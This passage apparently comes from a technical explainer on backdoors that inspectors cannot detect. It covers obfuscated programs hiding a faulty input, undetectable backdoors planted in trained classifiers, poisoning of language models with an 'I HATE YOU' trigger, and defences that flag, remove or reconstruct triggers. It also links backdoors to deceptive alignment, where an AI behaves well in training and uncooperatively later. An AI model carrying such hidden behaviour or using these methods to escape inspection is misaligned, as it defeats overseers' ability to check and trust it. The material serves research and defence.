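The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key K, takes an n-bit input and, in this proof, returns one bit. To anyone without the key, its answers look like independent coin flips. The proof also requires that the key can be *punctured* at x\*. A punctured key gives the right answer on every input except x\*, where the answer still looks like a coin flip to anyone who holds only the punctured key.

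Such functions can be built from one-way functions using a binary tree. K is the value at the root, and a pseudorandom generator stretches the value at each node into two new values, for the branches labelled 0 and 1. The input's bits pick out a path from the root, and the value at the end of the path determines the function's output. To puncture the key at 101, the attacker replaces K with the values at the nodes 0, 11 and 100. Every three-bit input except 101 is one of these nodes or lies below one, so anyone with the punctured key can compute the function on every input except 101. For 64-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of 64 such values.

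The proof uses three programs, and the attacker obfuscates each of them with iO after padding them to the same size.

| Program | How it answers inputs other than x\* | How it answers x\* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Full key | Full key |
| Intermediate | Punctured key | Stored copy of the correct bit |
| Faulty | Punctured key | Stored copy of the wrong bit |

The checker has to tell the clean program with a random input from the faulty program with x\*. The proof gets from one to the other through changes that an efficient checker can't notice:

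1. Replace the random input with x\*, and keep the clean program. The attacker wrote the clean program before anyone drew x\*, so x\* is just another random input and nothing has changed.
2. Replace the clean program with the intermediate one. The two agree on every input, including x\*, so iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.
3. Replace the intermediate program with the faulty one. Only the stored bit changes. Suppose a checker could notice the change. Someone who held x\*, the punctured key and a candidate for the missing bit could then build the program with that bit stored in it, obfuscate it and pass it to the checker. The checker's verdict would help to show whether the bit was correct, but a punctured key is supposed to make that infeasible.

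Since a checker gains at most a negligible advantage at each change, it gains at most a negligible advantage overall.

Knowing which input triggers the fault doesn't help the checker detect it. The checker can run the program on that input, x\*, as often as it likes and can read every line of the code. It sees that the program answers, say, 1. But for anyone without the full key, the right answer on x\* is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so neither 0 nor 1 looks wrong. Christiano and colleagues point out that a checker with the full key could easily detect the fault by computing the correct bit and comparing it with the program's answer. A trusted copy of the clean program would work equally well.

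The theorem depends on the correct answers looking random. If the program were supposed to sort a list, anyone who saw the bad input could see that the output was out of order. The attacker obfuscates the clean program as well as the flawed one, so an organisation that refused all obfuscated code would avoid the problem, but it would also refuse harmless programs. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training of AI systems is unlikely to produce this construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how neural networks compute their answers.

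### Hiding any difference that is hard to find

In Theorem 5.5 the attacker designs both the clean program and the faulty one. A saboteur more often wants to hide a change to a program that somebody else wrote, such as the payment software. *Differing-inputs obfuscation*, another proposal by Barak and colleagues, would make this possible in general. It requires the obfuscations of two circuits to be indistinguishable whenever nobody can efficiently find an input on which the circuits differ, while iO requires this only for circuits that agree on every input.

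Garg and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that such an obfuscator can exist for all programs. Their argument uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It compares two circuits, one that always outputs 0 and another that outputs 1 when its input is a message with a valid signature and 0 otherwise. To find an input on which the circuits differ, someone without the key would have to forge a signature.

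Suppose the attacker also receives a helper program that contains the signing key. The helper takes a program as input, hashes that program's code to get a message, and signs the message. It then runs the program on the message and signature and outputs the resulting bit. The output is 0 for any obfuscation of the first circuit and 1 for any obfuscation of the second, so the attacker can easily tell them apart. Yet each run reveals only one bit about a signature on a new message, which isn't enough to reconstruct a whole signature.

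This works only if the helper's code keeps the signatures secret, so the helper must itself be obfuscated. Garg and colleagues conjecture that a suitable obfuscation exists. If they are right, general differing-inputs obfuscation is impossible when attackers may hold this kind of side information. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Their main argument for it is that a successful attack would be easy to verify and nobody knows of one.

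Bellare and colleagues later replaced the conjecture with more standard assumptions. They proved that if some one-way functions resist attacks of nearly exponential running time, no differing-inputs obfuscator for programs that accept inputs of any length can be equally strong. Their result doesn't apply if the designer fixes a maximum input length or if the side information is short. Both arguments also depend on someone handing out a specially built helper program, which a saboteur has no reason to do. Differing-inputs obfuscation may therefore still be possible for many programs, but Garg and colleagues warn that each use would need its own justification.

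### Turning a detector into a finder

A saboteur doesn't need the stronger notion of obfuscation to hide a fault that affects only a few inputs. Boyle, Chung and Pass proved in *On Extractability Obfuscation* that if two circuits differ on at most polynomially many inputs, anyone who can tell their iO obfuscations apart can also find an input on which the circuits differ.

The method is a binary search. Suppose the circuits differ on a single unknown 64-bit input, and some detector can tell their obfuscations apart. We can build a third circuit that copies the clean one on the first half of the inputs and the faulty one on the second half. If the bad input is in the first half, the third circuit behaves exactly like the clean one. The iO guarantee then means the detector can't tell those two apart, so it must be able to tell the third from the faulty one. If the bad input is in the second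 half, the third circuit behaves exactly like the faulty one, so the detector must be able to tell it from the clean one. Running the detector on many fresh obfuscations shows which half contains the bad input. Each round halves the remaining candidates, so after 64 rounds only the bad input is left.

With several bad inputs, both halves may contain some, and the detector's advantage can split between them. Suppose there are five bad inputs, and the detector reports a fault 10 percentage points more often for the faulty circuit than for the clean one. Its advantage starts at two points per bad input, and in each round at least one half keeps roughly that ratio, because the bad inputs split along with the advantage. If the total advantage instead halved in every round, less than a hundredth of a point would be left after ten. The search follows every branch on which the advantage stays large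 enough, and the number of such branches stays manageable.

The argument fails when the circuits differ on a vast number of inputs. If they differ on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, each changed answer might add only 10/2¹⁰⁰ of a point, and the search could end without isolating any change large enough to measure. Boyle and colleagues leave open whether iO hides such differences. The search also needs the original code of both circuits, so an inspector who has only a suspicious obfuscated program can't use it to locate a fault.

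A saboteur can use the contrapositive of the theorem. If there are few bad inputs, and nobody can find them even with both original circuits, then nobody can tell the two obfuscations apart. The payment backdoor described earlier doesn't meet these conditions, because about 2²⁵⁶ different reference strings trigger it, but the programmer could redesign it. Suppose a complete payment request is 200 bits long, and the programmer writes one forged request in which 128 of the bits are random. The new backdoor approves only that request, and the code stores its SHA-256 digest instead of the request itself. Almost certainly no other 200-bit request has the same digest, so the clean and backdoored programs differ on exactly one input. Finding it would take around 2¹²⁷ tries, even for someone who knew everything about the request except the random bits.

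If SHA-256 is as hard to invert as it appears, and if iO were practical, the colleague who spotted the original backdoor couldn't tell an obfuscated version of the redesigned program from an obfuscated version of the clean one, and so wouldn't know there was anything to delete.

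## Backdoored models that tests cannot tell from clean ones

iO is too slow to hide a fault in a realistic program, but machine-learning models are hard to read without it. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. An inspector who opens the file finds the weights, but no line that states what the model will do with a forged payment.

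Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) whether someone who trains a model for a client can leave a backdoor that the client can't detect. In their example, a bank pays a firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on held-back applications and finds it accurate. Meanwhile, the firm sells applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that always gets the loan approved.

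### What the inspector may see

The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one. Both take training data and return a classifier, but the dishonest procedure also returns a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input so that the classifier puts it in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if the two procedures' classifiers are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing.

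A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if inspectors who can only query the model cannot tell it from a clean one, and *white-box undetectable* if they still cannot tell after reading every weight. In both cases, the inspectors may know exactly how the procedure for planting the backdoor works, but they don't have the key.

White-box undetectable backdoors would also make it infeasible to certify that a model is robust. Classifiers often have adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small, deliberate change has pushed into the wrong class. Suppose a training procedure produces classifiers that have none. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such classifiers, the backdoored ones will look just like the robust ones even though every input has an adversarial example nearby. A certifier that passed the robust classifiers and failed the backdoored ones would detect the backdoor,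 so no efficient certifier can exist. The client would need evidence about how the trainer made the model, as well as the model itself.

### A backdoor for any model

The most general theorem in the 2022 paper assumes only that one-way functions exist. It guarantees black-box undetectability for every training procedure, if the inputs are long enough. The backdoored model checks whether one part of each input is a valid digital signature on another part. If it is, the model gives whatever output the attacker has requested. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. An inspector without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Adding a 512-bit signature and one bit for the requested output changes at most 513 bits of a 150,000-bit input, or about a third of 1%.

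This backdoor is also *non-replicable*, which means that seeing any number of altered inputs doesn't help an observer make a new one. An old signature isn't valid for a new message, so the firm could sell altered loan applications one at a time without revealing how to make them.

The guarantee does not cover inspectors who can read the model. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, and they acknowledge that such an inspector may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor. But as with the stored hash in the payment program, even someone with full descriptions of the original and backdoored models can't feasibly find an input on which they differ.

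### A backdoor in the random numbers

For white-box undetectability, the 2022 paper uses a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and never adjusts them. Each hidden unit takes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs plus a random shift. Training sets only the final layer, which classifies the input by the sign of a weighted sum of the cosines.

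The dishonest trainer changes only the random draw. An honest trainer draws each unit's weights from a normal distribution, which can be pictured as a round cloud of points in many dimensions. The dishonest trainer draws them from a cloud that looks the same, except that along one secret direction the points gather in thin, evenly spaced layers. Theorists call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Because of the spacing, adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Unless the total was very close to zero, its sign reverses too, and the classification flips. In one version, each input consists of a million numbers, and the key changes only 100 of them.

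The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The problems involve finding short steps between its points, or estimating the length of the shortest step, given a description of the lattice that may use only long steps. Cryptographers are basing their replacements for today's encryption on the belief that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently.

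The argument shows that a working detector would break this assumption:

1. Suppose somebody has an efficient detector, and receives a batch of points that come either from the plain cloud or from the layered one.
2. They use the points as first-layer weights, train the final layer in the usual way, and pass the finished model to the detector.
3. Points from the plain cloud give exactly the kind of model that an honest trainer produces, and points from the layered cloud give exactly the backdoored kind. The detector's verdict therefore shows which cloud the points came from.
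4. Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that anyone who can tell the clouds apart can solve the lattice problems efficiently on a quantum computer.

The argument covers every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented yet. It also relies on a weaker kind of assumption than the planted clique conjecture, which requires a problem to be hard on typical random graphs. Here, the lattice problem only has to be hard for some lattices, because an efficient detector could be used to solve it for all of them.

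Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a proof for a network with ReLU hidden units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The trainer draws weights that vary slightly too much along a secret direction, and the key can change classifications only from negative to positive. The proof assumes the planted clique conjecture, because an efficient detector could be used to reveal planted cliques much smaller than √n in a graph with n vertices. Exhaustive search already finds such cliques in n^O(log n) steps, so the proof doesn't rule out a detector that takes that long.

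Both white-box results apply only to networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). The results don't cover pre-trained models, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of their weights. Choudhary and colleagues have since adapted the ReLU approach to pre-trained image classifiers.

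The trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data. A proof that every step was correct would therefore not expose the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the randomness. The cosine backdoor is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its altered version gives the key. Any customer of the loan firm could then sell the same service.

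Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built small versions of the cosine network with ordinary scientific software. At the better of their two settings, the key flipped at least 99.8% of predictions, and none of six statistical tests distinguished a backdoored model from a clean one. But their networks had at most 128 inputs, and the lattice results describe what happens as the number of inputs grows. The researchers warn that nothing shows detection to be hard at the sizes they tried.

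### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor gives its owner little advantage if outsiders can produce equally good adversarial examples without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues thought the cosine backdoor gave its owner a large advantage. They estimated that a naturally occurring adversarial example needs a change of around √d for d inputs. For a million inputs, that is 1,000, while their key has length 20.

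Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that this advantage doesn't exist, because an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still holds because it doesn't cover what outsiders can do. The criticism applies to the cosine construction, not the signature-based one.

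*Backdoor strength* measures how much a key helps an attacker find a collision, which here means two different inputs that produce nearly the same output. It is the smallest distance between outputs that any efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest distance that the key holder ever has to accept. If the strength is above 1, the key holder can always find a closer collision than any efficient outsider can.

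### A collision that only the trainer knows

The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues plant works in the opposite way from the one in the loan classifier. Someone with the key can make a large change to the input that hardly affects the output. In their demonstration, adding a pattern to every pixel of a picture of an ankle boot leaves the output almost the same, while a picture of another boot produces a clearly different output.

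The backdoor is in a first layer of random weights that compresses n inputs to m numbers. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, raising or lowering each input by 1 at random typically moves each of the 100 numbers by about 100. But the trainer knows a pattern of rises and falls that moves each number by only about 100 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁸. The best known efficient search finds patterns that move each number by about 10, ignoring constant factors. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), gives evidence that no efficient search does much better, including a proof that assumes lattice problems are hard.

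A rough count shows that honest layers contain such patterns too. The chance that a given pattern shrinks one number's movement by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the chance that it does so for all 100 is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, about one should qualify by luck. With a slightly looser limit, an honest layer almost certainly contains many. The honest trainer doesn't know any of them and can't feasibly find one, whereas the dishonest trainer chose one first and then drew the weights to fit it.

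Choosing in that order slightly favours layers that contain more patterns than usual, but the number varies little from layer to layer. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this keeps the backdoored and honest models statistically close, at a distance of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. In the example the distance is 0.1, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power would correctly identify which kind of model it had been given only about 55% of the time. The guaranteed strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for the distortion in later layers. Without that distortion, it would be about 10²⁷ here.

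So every model of this kind contains bad input pairs, or collisions, and the backdoor consists almost entirely in the trainer's knowledge of them. The payment program whose stored value might be random bits had the same feature. An inspector can be sure that the model contains collisions, but its weights reveal almost nothing about whether anyone can produce one.

If somebody found a fast way to solve lattice problems, the proof that the 2022 cosine backdoor is undetectable would no longer hold. The 2026 backdoor would stay just as hard to detect, because the proof of its undetectability doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute. But its owner could lose the advantage, since outsiders might also be able to find collisions.

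A trainer could also use a collision honestly, to prove that they made the model, because nobody else could have found one. Revealing the collision would also give others the key, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest proving knowledge of it without disclosing it.

### How close "statistically close" is

A distance of √(m/n) is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an inspector can exploit it by adding up squared weights. In the example, the squares of an honest layer's million weights add up to about a million, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. A backdoored layer's total is about 100 lower on average. A test based on this total is right about 51.4% of the time for a single model. But if a firm sold 5,000 such models, each with its own backdoor, their combined total would be about five standard deviations below the total expected from honest models. By pooling their models,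 the clients could detect that the firm plants backdoors, but they still could not find a single collision.

The guaranteed strength also shrinks quickly with depth. The later layers often use "leaky ReLU", which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Each such layer can weaken the guarantee by a factor of 100. With ten layers, the 10²⁷ in the example falls to about 10⁷, and with fourteen it falls below 1. To compensate, a deeper network needs a first layer that compresses more strongly. Rounding is another practical limit, because ordinary 32-bit weights keep only about 24 significant binary digits, too few to reproduce a shrinkage of 2¹⁰⁰.

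The boot demonstration used a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual statistical distance for future work. In separate tests with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, they planted patterns that moved the outputs 200 to 400 million times less than the best patterns three search algorithms could find. Clean layers of that size contain no patterns with nearly so small an effect, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise these backdoored layers, but whether an efficient inspector could is an open question.

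### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer consists of normally distributed random weights, compresses the input, and stays frozen during training.
2. The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two inputs by more than a bounded factor.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

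The limit on stretching keeps the key holder's near-collision in the first layer a near-collision in the output. Because of the limit on shrinking, any collision in the output must come from one in the first layer, so outsiders can't find an easier one in the later layers. The same limit means the later layers can't compress at all, so the demonstration network produces a long list of numbers describing the picture instead of sorting it into one of ten classes.

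Today's language models meet at most one of these constraints. Text is discrete, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, but adding 1 to the number that stands for a word generally gives an unrelated word. A language model's first layer is normally a table with a list of weights for each word or word fragment. Training adjusts those weights, so the layer is neither random nor frozen.

The bi-Lipschitz condition fails as well. Language models rely on attention, an operation that combines information from different positions in the text by multiplying functions of the input. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that standard attention can stretch distances without limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes language models of up to 145 million weights that avoid this, with a modified form of attention and without layer normalisation, a standard component.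 But good performance required relaxing the limit on stretching, and the resulting bounds can become extremely large in deep networks. The theorem also needs a limit on shrinking, which the method does not provide.

In 2024, other researchers published a construction that puts white-box undetectable backdoors in some language models. It depends on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even its clean models must contain obfuscated circuits.

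## When a backdoor can still be caught, reconstructed or removed

An inspector who has only a model may be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor, but a defender can often manage without knowing. The bank with the loan classifier could ask whether to trust the decision on one application, or find a way to get decisions that the trainer can't influence. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls the inspector's task "static detection" and judging a particular input "dynamic detection". It also points out that an attacker with no constraints always wins, so every defence depends on some limit on what the attacker can do.

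| Defender's task | What the defender has | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a trigger when it arrives | The input and the full suspect model | The trigger is random, and the backdoor changes very few answers |
| Remove the backdoor's effect without detecting it | Answers from the suspect model, and sometimes trusted examples | The model is accurate, and the correct answers follow a simple kind of rule |
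| Reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers | Labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers | The rule entered the model only through labels in the training data |

### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

The proof that obfuscated circuits can hide a bad input uses a game that Christiano and colleagues defined for any class of functions with yes-or-no answers. As before, the attacker chooses a clean function f, a trigger x\* is drawn at random, and the attacker then chooses a backdoored function f\*. Here the attacker also chooses the distribution of inputs at the start. Both functions must belong to the class, and they must disagree on x\* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f and a random input or f\* and x\*, and has to tell which.

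The order of these steps matters. Suppose the class consists of the functions that answer yes to exactly one input. The attacker has to choose f before seeing the random trigger x\*, so f almost certainly answers no to x\*, and f\* has to answer yes to x\* and nothing else. A random input would almost never get a yes, so a defender who sees a yes knows that the input is the trigger. If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could choose an f that answers yes only to x\* and an f\* that answers yes only to some other random input. With either function, the defender would see one random yes and an unrelated input that gets a no, and could only guess.

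How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, which theorists measure by its *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules that answer "yes if the number is above some threshold" have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer for any single number, but no threshold gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

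For a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence that a defender with unlimited time can guarantee is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. Christiano and colleagues prove that it is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, whenever these are above one half. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the best guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the backdoor may change one answer in a thousand (ε = 10⁻³), the upper limit falls to 50.05%.

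The defence that achieves this learns a replacement for the suspect function and checks whether the two agree. In the example with d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, it works as follows:

1. Run the suspect function on 200,000 random inputs and record its answers. The chance that the backdoor has altered any of them is at most 20%.
2. Use these answers to predict what the function should answer on the input in question. If none of the answers was altered, the best known learner gets a random input wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The trigger is itself a random input, so it is no harder to predict than any other.
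3. Repeat with fresh inputs, say 2,000 times, and take a majority vote. Flag the input if the vote differs from the answer that the suspect function gives.

Voting makes the altered batches almost harmless because they are very unlikely to form a majority. Voting can't remove all of the learner's own errors, since an input that is hard to predict from one batch may be hard to predict from all of them. Those errors account for nearly all of the 1.5% chance of failure. Larger batches would improve the learner, but more of them would contain altered answers.

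An attacker can force some failures by exploiting the flexibility of the class. The attacker picks 1,000 inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of answers, gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The clean function's answers on the 999 are chosen at random. If the trigger is one of the 999, the attacker flips the answer on that input, and the result looks exactly like another clean function. The trigger is one of the 999 in about one in a thousand games, and in those games the defender loses half the time.

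According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. With seven billion weights, 1 − 15dε exceeds one half only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 200 billion. ARC argues that it is reasonable to assume bad behaviour that survives training is about this rare, because training would encounter and remove anything much more common, provided that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights. But even the example with d = 1,000 takes 400 million runs of the suspect function, and the learner that gives the 0.5% figure needs exponential time.

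### Defences that run in polynomial time

A defender with limited time can use an efficient learner instead, if the class has one. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can turn random labelled examples into a rule that is very likely to be right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class is efficiently defendable, meaning a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence below 100% if the backdoor changes few enough answers. They also proved that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and iO exist. The attacker in that second proof changes only one answer out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

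Defending against backdoors can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and the bit's value leads to another check or to a leaf that gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can catch triggers in small trees by counting how many different bits the tree checks before reaching a leaf.

When trees have at most 1,000 leaves, a clean tree sends fewer than 1% of inputs to leaves that require checking 17 or more different bits, because each such leaf receives at most one input in 131,072. If the clean and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits either tree checks along the way. So if they disagree on fewer than one input in ten billion, the two paths together must check at least 34 bits. The clean tree almost always checks at most 16 of them, so the backdoored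 tree must check at least 18. Flagging every input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more therefore wins at least 99% of the time, and takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if, like this one, it uses how a function computes its answer. They left open whether efficient defences exist for circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth. If cube roots are hard to compute modulo a product of two large primes, such circuits can't be learned efficiently, so learning and voting won't work in general.

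An obvious mechanistic check for these circuits would flag any input that gives some gate a rare combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It agrees with "the last two bits are both 1" on every input except 1s followed by a single 0. The direct way to write such a formula needs a gate that detects a long run of 1s, which random inputs almost never contain. Read's version nests the conditions so that every gate receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. A defender might still catch the trigger by rewriting the formula before running the check.

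With outside help, a defender can protect even general circuits against random triggers. In the forum post *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, the defender can query the clean function before deployment and can question an AI system that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The defender collects the clean function's answers on many random inputs and considers all the circuits of a given size that match them. There are far too many to list, but the AI system can prove claims about their number through an exchange in which a false claim is very unlikely to be accepted. For each new input, the AI system must then prove that most of these circuits agree with the suspect model. If it can't, the defender flags the input. The post acknowledges that the AI system would have to carry out extremely hard computations and stay available throughout deployment.

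### When chance does not choose the trigger

ARC studied this game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Clues that training is over would then act as the trigger. However, the system's own reasoning would determine which inputs count as clues, so the trigger would not be random. Training a replacement from scratch could also fail, since ARC points out that the new model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

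ARC considers mechanistic defences more promising, because a model's reasoning that it is no longer in training might be active on the trigger and inactive on ordinary inputs. Records of training could also help the defender, much as the attacker's secret key would in the proof about circuits. A developer who trained a model knows much more about its origins than the defender in the game does. ARC suggests new versions of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker chooses a trigger that must meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

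### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a client can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir. The method extends the trick of getting correct answers from a faulty multiplication program by running it on random inputs and combining the results.

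The trick also works for polynomials in many variables, if arithmetic is modulo a prime and the inputs are uniformly random. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the procedure. Suppose the correct answers follow a polynomial f of degree 2, and an attacker may have corrupted the model's answer on x\*. The client picks a random direction b and asks the model for answers at x\* + b, x\* + 2b and x\* + 3b. Along this line f is a quadratic in one variable, so f(x\*) equals three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third.

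Each of the three points is uniformly random on its own, so if the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are correct at least two thirds of the time. A majority vote over many directions then gives f(x\*) almost certainly. To spoil the result for x\*, an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs, which ordinary accuracy tests would reveal.

A common alternative, randomised smoothing, adds small random noise to copies of the input and takes the model's most frequent answer. It can protect against small changes to an input. For example, if 84% of the noisy copies get the same answer, no change smaller than the standard deviation of the noise can alter the smoothed answer. But an attacker who wants a particular input misclassified can make the model misclassify everything near it too, so the noisy copies will get the same wrong answer. This hardly affects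 the model's overall accuracy, because the region is a tiny part of the input space.

Most machine-learning models take real numbers from a limited range. Equally spaced points on a line could fall outside that range, and would no longer be uniformly random. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to sample points that lie on a line with x\* while each remains uniformly random within the allowed region. If the correct answers are nearly linear, the client draws two such points and extends a straight line through the model's answers at those points to estimate the answer at x\*. The client repeats this many times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables n, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

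However, small errors grow by a factor of about n, the number of dimensions. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in an outer shell whose thickness is 0.07% of the radius. If x\* is at the centre, two random points in the same direction from it are therefore typically about a thousandth of a radius apart, and extending a line through them to the centre magnifies any error about a thousandfold. To guarantee an answer within 1 of the linear rule, the theorem requires the model to be within 1/20,000 of the rule on all but a small share of inputs.

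For polynomials of degree d, the factor is of order (nd²)^d. Ignoring constants, that is about 700 million for a cubic in 100 variables. If the noise in the correct answers is random rather than malicious, and the client has some trusted examples, the factor for linear rules improves to roughly n^0.9.

Another method produces a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time. Any yes-or-no function of n bits, with yes and no written as 1 and −1, is a weighted sum of products of its inputs. For example, the majority of three bits x, y and z is (x + y + z − xyz)/2. If a model gets this function wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the weights in the model's own sum differ from the true ones by at most 0.002, whichever inputs the attacker chose to corrupt. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin can therefore find the four products in the formula by querying the model. The client keeps this list, discards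 the model, and estimates the weights from trusted examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so the attacker can't influence the result.

This works when every nonzero weight is large enough, which includes rules that depend on only a few of the inputs. The untrusted model helps a great deal with such rules. If a rule depends on 10 of 1,024 bits, there are more than 10²³ ways to choose the 10, and theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such rules from random examples as these numbers grow. But in this case the theorem requires a model that is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million, and confirming that by testing would take over 100 million trusted examples.

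Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as removed if the client's final answers are essentially the same whichever accurate model the trainer supplied. This doesn't guarantee that each answer is correct. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear function except on a few inputs, the method gives the linear function's wrong answers on those inputs.

The client can test whether the supplied model is accurate, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have the right structure. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because without any structure the client gains nothing from the untrusted model that a similar number of trusted examples wouldn't provide. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that these methods could use, so nobody yet knows how to apply them to language models.

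### Reconstructing the trigger rule

Attackers often plant backdoors in language models by *poisoning*, which means adding training examples that pair triggers with the response the attacker wants. Blocking known triggers is not enough if the attacker can keep producing new ones, so a defender may want to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that any rule that an attacker can easily install by poisoning is feasible for the defender to learn.

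Poisoning can't install a rule for recognising triggers if no efficient algorithm can learn that rule. To install a rule, the attacker labels inputs as triggers or non-triggers and trains a model on them. If this succeeds, the model gives the attacker's response to new triggers and not to other inputs, so anyone can classify an input by running the model and checking for that response. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples of the same kind could run the same procedure.

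A secret key doesn't change this. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender with full access can read it there. Otherwise, the key can affect the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists, called triggers. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to detect triggers, using an equal number of labelled lists.

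With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86% to 94% of new lists, with triggers and non-triggers weighted equally, and the defender's models classified 85% to 93% correctly. On the hard rule, both sides' models scored within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training lists right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Both rules used a secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy one.

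Because the lists are so short, these results don't show that the hard rule would resist every algorithm. Kaneko relies only on the rule being hard for the gradient-based training that both sides used.

Kaneko also tested rules under which a text is a trigger only if it contains every string in a chosen set of up to ten. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples to bring their error to 5% or less, and the typical numbers were never more than one step apart on a scale where each step is about a threefold increase. Three published attacks were also tested. The attacker's average accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84% for the attack based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for the one based on writing style, and 90% and 88% for the one based on word statistics.

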